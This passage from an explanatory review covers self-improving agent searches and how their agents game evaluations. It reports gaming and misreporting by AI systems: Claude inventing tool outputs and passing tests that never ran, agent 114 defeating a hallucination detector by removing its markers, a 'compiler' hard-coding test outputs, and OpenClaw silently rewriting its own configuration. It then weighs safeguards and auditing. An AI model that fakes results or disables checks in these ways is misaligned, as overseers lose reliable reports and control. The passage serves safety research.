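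An archive also wastes attempts if its members are nearly the same. But rewarding difference alone can favor useless ideas, because they can be very unusual. *IDEAgent* (2026), a system for generating research ideas, therefore searches for quality and diversity together. The paper argues that pursuing quality alone often produces similar ideas, while pursuing diversity alone often produces many that are trivial or unsound.

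Storing old versions takes few resources compared with testing their descendants, so a system can delay choosing between greedy and archive search. AIDE², for example, could search greedily until progress stops and then, like AdaptiveSearch, return to its stored agents.

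## How archived agents game their evaluations, and what oversight can catch

Retesting an agent corrects a score it got by luck but not one it got by cheating, because a trick that works once usually works again. The best-documented case of cheating in an archive-based search comes from a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which Zhang and colleagues used the search to try to stop agents from inventing tool calls. One agent got a perfect score by disabling the check for invented calls.

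### Made-up tool calls

Normally, Claude 3.5 Sonnet requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, and Claude receives the output. When the record of earlier calls became very long, Claude tended to write both the request and the output itself, as plain text. In one example, it reported running six tests of Django's database code that all passed in 0.001 seconds, and explained what each one verified, although no test had run. Sakana AI says these fake logs became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated its code changes as having passed.

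Zhang and colleagues ran the search for 150 rounds to find a fix. They tested each agent on only three SWE-bench tasks, because an agent that invents calls on one task will probably do so on others. On each task, an agent could earn up to one point for a log without invented calls. It could earn a second point, for using tools in every call to Claude, only if it had earned the first. The score was the average over the three tasks and ranged from 0 to 2.

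To detect invented tool calls, Zhang and colleagues had the agent's code write special markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. If Claude imitated these log entries in its own text, it copied the markers too, so the detector searched that text for them. The researchers hid the detector's code from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

### A score of 1.67 and a false score of 2.0

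Agent 96 had the second-highest score, 1.67, which fits full marks on two tasks and one point on the third. Its ancestors had first improved the logging and then tried several remedies, such as deleting a call from Claude's text if no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues say that agent 96 solved the problem to some extent and did not cheat. Deleting an invented call keeps the agent from relying on it later, but it may also delete the markers the detector looks for, so we can't tell from the score how often Claude still invented calls.

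Agent 114 scored 2.0 after only two modifications. The second replaced the markers with entries listing each tool's name, input and result. The log then had no markers for Claude to copy, so the detector found nothing, however many tool calls Claude invented.

The edit broke an explicit instruction, but it does not look like sabotage. A comment in the code describes it as a switch to a "structured format", and a programmer might make the same change to tidy up. Since the agent could not read the detector, it may not have known what the edit would do. The search would reward the edit whether or not the agent knew, because selection depends only on the score.

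Zhang and colleagues report that agents cheated more often when they could read the detector, but they give no rates. Hiding the detector makes it harder to disable on purpose, but an edit could still disable it by accident. If one edit in 100 did so, a run of 150 edits would have a 78 percent chance of including at least one such edit. The search would then give the resulting agent a high score.

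### How often a search builds on a false score

Suppose an agent in one of the main Darwin Gödel Machine runs had found a way to score 0.95 without solving the tasks. Before it had any children, the published selection rule would give it a weight of 0.99, about twice the 0.50 for a childless agent with an honest score of 0.50. After one working child, its weight would fall to 0.49. Greedy search would instead select the cheating agent every time until another agent scored higher.

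Agents with a perfect score cannot become parents, so the search would not build on a trick that fakes every result, but this rule would not exclude an agent whose trick fakes 95 percent of them.

Zhang and colleagues do not say how they applied this rule in the tool-use experiment, where scores ranged from 0 to 2, although the formula was designed for scores from 0 to 1. If they used the scores unchanged or divided them by two, agent 114 was not eligible to be a parent. They do not report whether it had any descendants.

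Other selection rules give a false score more influence. The table compares a cheating agent that scores 0.95 with an honest one that scores 0.50. For the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, both agents have the same number of children. For the Huxley-Gödel Machine, both have taken 20 tests and have no descendants.

| Search | How often it picks the cheating agent |
|---|---|
| Linear | Only while it is the latest version |
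| Greedy | Always |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 2 times as often as the honest agent |
| Hyperagents, one cheating agent | 5 times as often |
| Hyperagents, three cheating agents | About 45 times as often |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | In over 99 percent of choices between the two |

The figures for Hyperagents rise because it compares each agent with the average of the three best scores. One false score of 0.95 and two genuine scores of 0.50 average 0.65. Three false scores of 0.95 raise the average to 0.95, far above honest agents' scores. Using this average instead of a fixed value therefore makes the search more vulnerable to false scores.

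### How a trick spreads through an archive

An agent's weight falls with each working child, but this does little to limit a cheating branch as a whole, because the child inherits the trick and usually the false score. The penalty mostly spreads attempts within the branch. In the example, the cheating agent starts with a weight of 0.99. After its first child, the two have a combined weight of 1.48. After a second, the branch has a weight of 1.98 if the first child produced it, or 2.31 if the original agent did. An honest branch starting at 0.50 grows in the same way, but at every stage the search picks it about half as often as a cheating branch of the same shape.

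Inherited tricks would also inflate the Huxley-Gödel Machine's clade estimate, because a clade full of cheating descendants would look exceptionally productive.

An archive keeps the agents created before one began gaming its evaluation, so a person who discovers the trick can restart the search from them. The cheating agent also stays in the archive, and unless someone removes or retests it, the search can return to it long after its branch has stopped producing new agents.

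### Search rules and cheating in SpecBench

Zhao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether the choice of search rule affects cheating. Their benchmark, SpecBench, has 30 programming tasks, ranging from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. None of the three search rules compared in an earlier section consistently reduced the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model's capability matters more than the search rule.

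In the most extreme case, an agent had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each test program in this table and returned the stored output. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search used AIDE's greedy rule and selected the lookup table instead.

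Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's rule, a search choosing between the real compiler and the lookup table would have picked the compiler 37 percent of the time, so work on it could have continued. But a search that reports its highest-scoring version at the end would still have returned the lookup table. An archive can preserve genuine solutions during a search, but selecting one at the end requires a better test. SpecBench did not include a search rule of this kind, so whether it would help in practice is untested.

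Longer searches did not remove the gap, and in several set-ups it grew. The 90th-percentile gap also rose by 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Most failures were less blatant than the lookup table. On a database task, agents often wrote separate code for each type of query. One such program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden tests, which combined several features in one query. Zhao and colleagues do not regard this as deliberate cheating, but it affects selection in the same way, because the program scores higher on the visible tests than a better-designed one that fails a few of them.

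Adding visible tests that combine features shrank the gap from 35 to 9 points on the database task but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task.

### What each safeguard would miss

SpecBench and the tool-use experiment provide three cases against which to compare safeguards. The entries below are judgements based on how each case worked.

| Safeguard | Removed markers | Lookup-table compiler | Separate database features |
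|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator outside the editable code | Only if it also records the tool calls | No | No |
| Held-out tests | No | Yes | Yes, if they combine features |
| Sandbox | No | Only if it contains no other compiler | No |
| Lineage records | If someone understands the edit | If someone reads the code | Less likely |
| Retesting the branch | Once someone has repaired the detector | With hidden tests | With hidden tests |
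| Safety as part of the score | No, this was the score it gamed | No | No |

**Evaluators outside the agent.** In the tool-use experiment, the agents could not edit the detector, but their code wrote the markers the detector relied on. A more secure design would record each tool call in the program that runs the tools, where the agents could not alter the record, as SelfSearch does with its editing records. Zhang and colleagues go further and suggest an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate and halt the rest. Even a well-protected evaluator has to process the agent's output, which is how AlphaEvolve could gain points with a list that redefined its own length.

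**Held-out tests.** New tasks exposed the lookup-table compiler but would not have exposed agent 114, whose trick works on any task that uses the same detector. Held-out tasks also protect only the final measurement. The Hyperagents paper (Zhang et al.) acknowledges that withholding test tasks prevents leaks but does not stop agents from gaming the training score. That score decides which agents become parents, so a search can use most of its budget on descendants of a cheating agent before anyone runs the final test.

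Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make a more general argument that no finite set of tests can solve the problem. In their model, an agent divides a limited amount of effort among several qualities of its work. The designer values quality i by w_i, and the evaluation rewards it by r_i if it measures it at all. The agent behaves as if the weights were

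λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i for measured qualities, and (1 − λ)w_i for the rest,

where λ is the extent to which the evaluation, and not the designer's real aim, drives its behaviour. As long as λ is above zero, unmeasured qualities lose out. Suppose two qualities matter equally, the test measures one of them, λ is 0.5, and each quality improves with the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal division of effort is 50–50, but the agent spends 80 percent on the measured quality.

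Wang and Huang add that the problem gets worse as agents gain tools, because every pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Going from 10 tools to 20 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190. If evaluation effort grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of qualities it covers shrinks towards zero.

This matters for systems that keep adding tools to themselves, but the conclusion depends on assumptions that don't always hold. In the model, effort on one quality does nothing for the others, but a better editing tool can make an agent both more accurate and more careful. Each quality in the model also needs its own evaluation effort, but one realistic task can test many tools together. The argument gives a reason to expect blind spots in any benchmark, but not an estimate of how much harm they do.

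The Darwin Gödel Machine runs its agents in sandboxes with time limits and restricted network access. These limits contain the damage from bad code, but only if the code can't change them, which The AI Scientist tried to do. Sandboxing would not have caught agent 114, because it only edited its own code, as it was supposed to.

**Lineage records.** Sakana AI says its team caught the removed markers quickly because the archive records every change. But this was an easy case. The agent's perfect score gave the researchers a reason to inspect it, they had only two edits to check, and they knew what removing the markers meant because they had designed them. A reviewer without that knowledge could mistake the change for a harmless clean-up, particularly if the agent's score were unremarkable.

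The records also need a trustworthy source. An inspector who relied on Claude's own account of the six Django tests would have concluded that they passed.

Language models can help with the reading. Zhao and colleagues cite EvilGenie, a study in which AI judges detected reward hacking better than held-out tests did. They also cite TRACE, a collection of 517 records covering 54 types of hack, of which GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, detected only 63 percent. At that rate, a judge would catch all of five unrelated hacks only about 10 percent of the time, and one missed hack is enough to start a branch. Newer models may do better, but the agents that write the code are also improving.

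**Removing or retesting a branch.** Once someone finds a trick, the lineage shows which agents may have inherited it. Deleting them all is cheap but discards any useful edits made since. Retesting them with a corrected evaluator keeps those edits but costs more. Testing 20 descendants on 60 tasks each would cost about $7,000 on SWE-bench and $100 on Polyglot at the original experiments' prices. A system can spread this cost by retesting an agent only when the search returns to it, as the Red Queen Gödel Machine does after replacing its reviewer.

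The trick can spread to other branches through the shared records of Group-Evolving Agents or the inspirations in AlphaEvolve's prompts, and both methods can miss those copies. A complete search would have to trace what each agent read as well as its ancestry. Meta Agent Search has no separate branches to remove.

**Safety as a selection criterion.** A search can also reward agents for being safe. Rosser and Foerster (2025) did this in AgentBreeder, an evolutionary search for multi-agent scaffolds. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how scaffolds affect safety measurements, reports that AgentBreeder achieved a "79.4% safety uplift". This suggests that the same kind of search that improves coding can improve measured safety. AIDE²'s hacking rate, by contrast, fell without an explicit reward for safety.

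But agents can also game a safety score, as agent 114 did in the tool-use experiment, which Zhang and colleagues had presented as a preliminary test of whether self-improvement could make agents safer. The search also has to measure safety again after each self-modification, because each one changes the scaffold and a parent's good safety result may not hold for its child. *Safety Under Scaffolding* cites work by Yin and colleagues on 750 tasks for embodied agents, in which the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did.

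### Whether people can audit these searches

Some of the earliest doubts about controlling such searches came from researchers who build them. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) ask whether anyone can constrain an open-ended search to safe products without losing the creativity that makes it useful. Clune co-wrote both the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents papers years later.

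The designer's ideal objective can differ from the explicit incentives in the algorithm, and the agents that the search produces can have incentives of their own. In the tool-use experiment, the ideal objective was an agent that never invents tool calls, and the explicit incentive was a score based on markers. The agents themselves may have had other tendencies, such as a habit of tidying code. Agent 114 met the explicit incentive but not the ideal objective.

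In most machine learning, the explicit incentive directly expresses the goal. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that in open-ended search it is often only a guess about which pressures will eventually produce something valuable, which makes the result harder to control. Biological evolution, for example, selected for survival and reproduction and produced human intelligence, but also people who use birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues regard some of this divergence as good, because much of what people value does not serve reproduction. They therefore see a tension with the usual approach to AI safety, which tries to tie a system closely to a specified objective.

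Ecoffet and colleagues leave open whether open-ended search can be controlled. Small changes at the start of a search can have large effects later, which may make its products impossible to predict. But regularities may also lead searches to similar results, so they propose studying how much the outcome changes when a search is restarted.

Later experiments provide some evidence of such regularities. The Darwin Gödel Machine and SelfSearch both arrived at exact text replacement, and hyperagents wrote a version of the same textbook selection rule in all five runs. Some hacks also recur, so AlphaEvolve's developers could give their critique agent a list of known patterns. New hacks still appeared during the runs, so knowing a search's usual results is not enough to predict everything it might find.

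Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, take a more pessimistic view. They define open-endedness from the standpoint of an observer who tries to predict what the system will produce. Let M_t be the observer's knowledge at time t, A an output of the system, and L the size of the prediction error. The system keeps producing novelty if, for every later time t′, there is a still later time t* with

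E[L(M_t, A_t′)] < E[L(M_t, A_t*)].

An observer who stops learning at time t will therefore find later outputs increasingly hard to predict. Sheth and colleagues conclude that a safety check is valid only for a limited time, because a pass today is weak evidence that the agent's more novel descendants are safe.

The definition also has a second condition, which makes their conclusion less bleak. The outputs must be learnable, meaning that an observer who has seen more of the history predicts better:

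E[L(M_t, A_t*)] > E[L(M_t′, A_t*)], for t < t′ < t*.

By this definition, people who keep studying a search get better at predicting it, so the argument is a stronger objection to one-off approval than to continuous auditing. An output can also be hard to predict without being dangerous, and Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone do not imply that a system will become misaligned. The archive systems are also less open-ended than the definition requires, because most pursue a fixed benchmark score.

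Continuous auditing works only if someone reviews the agent's changes. Sheth and colleagues cite a report about OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. The changes were in plain text, but nobody noticed for two weeks that the agent's behaviour had drifted.

Sheth and colleagues want researchers to deal with these risks before developing open-ended systems much further. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) instead argues for working on safety and open-endedness together, because the solutions may depend on the system's design. It treats solving the safety problems as a minimum requirement for any open-ended system worth building.

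How much work an audit takes depends on the system. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 agents in about two weeks, fewer than six a day, and AIDE² proposed about 12 rewrites a day. One person could read the changes at that rate, but no one could read the two million programs of a FunSearch run. Someone who only wants to use the final agent can start with its lineage, which is much smaller than the archive. The best SWE-bench agent was six modifications from the first, and agent 114 was two. Checking a lineage protects the user from inherited tricks, but it does not show whether false scores elsewhere in the archive drew the search away from better agents.

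The Hyperagents paper expresses less confidence in auditing than Sakana AI's account of the earlier system, although Zhang led the research on both. Zhang and colleagues released their logs and code changes, but warn that self-improving systems could evolve "far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret". They also say their safeguards may become strained or infeasible as the systems grow more capable. They propose weighing the benefits of such systems against how much people are willing to trust them, instead of relying only on absolute guarantees or full interpretability. This approach accepts that people won't read every change, but they don't specify who would decide how much trust is enough.

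If people cannot read every change, oversight depends more on the tests. Zhang and colleagues recommend varied tests that researchers replace periodically, several measures, and continued human oversight. Replacing tests makes it harder for a trick to survive for many generations, but it also makes old and new scores difficult to compare, so the system has to retest the agents it might still use as parents.

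Zhang and colleagues also point out that an agent can cause harm by doing exactly what its score rewards. Their paper-reviewing agents learned to predict human reviewers' decisions, so they would reproduce any bias in those decisions and could amplify it. An auditor looking only for cheating would miss this bias. To find it, the auditor would have to examine the human decisions that the search used as its standard.
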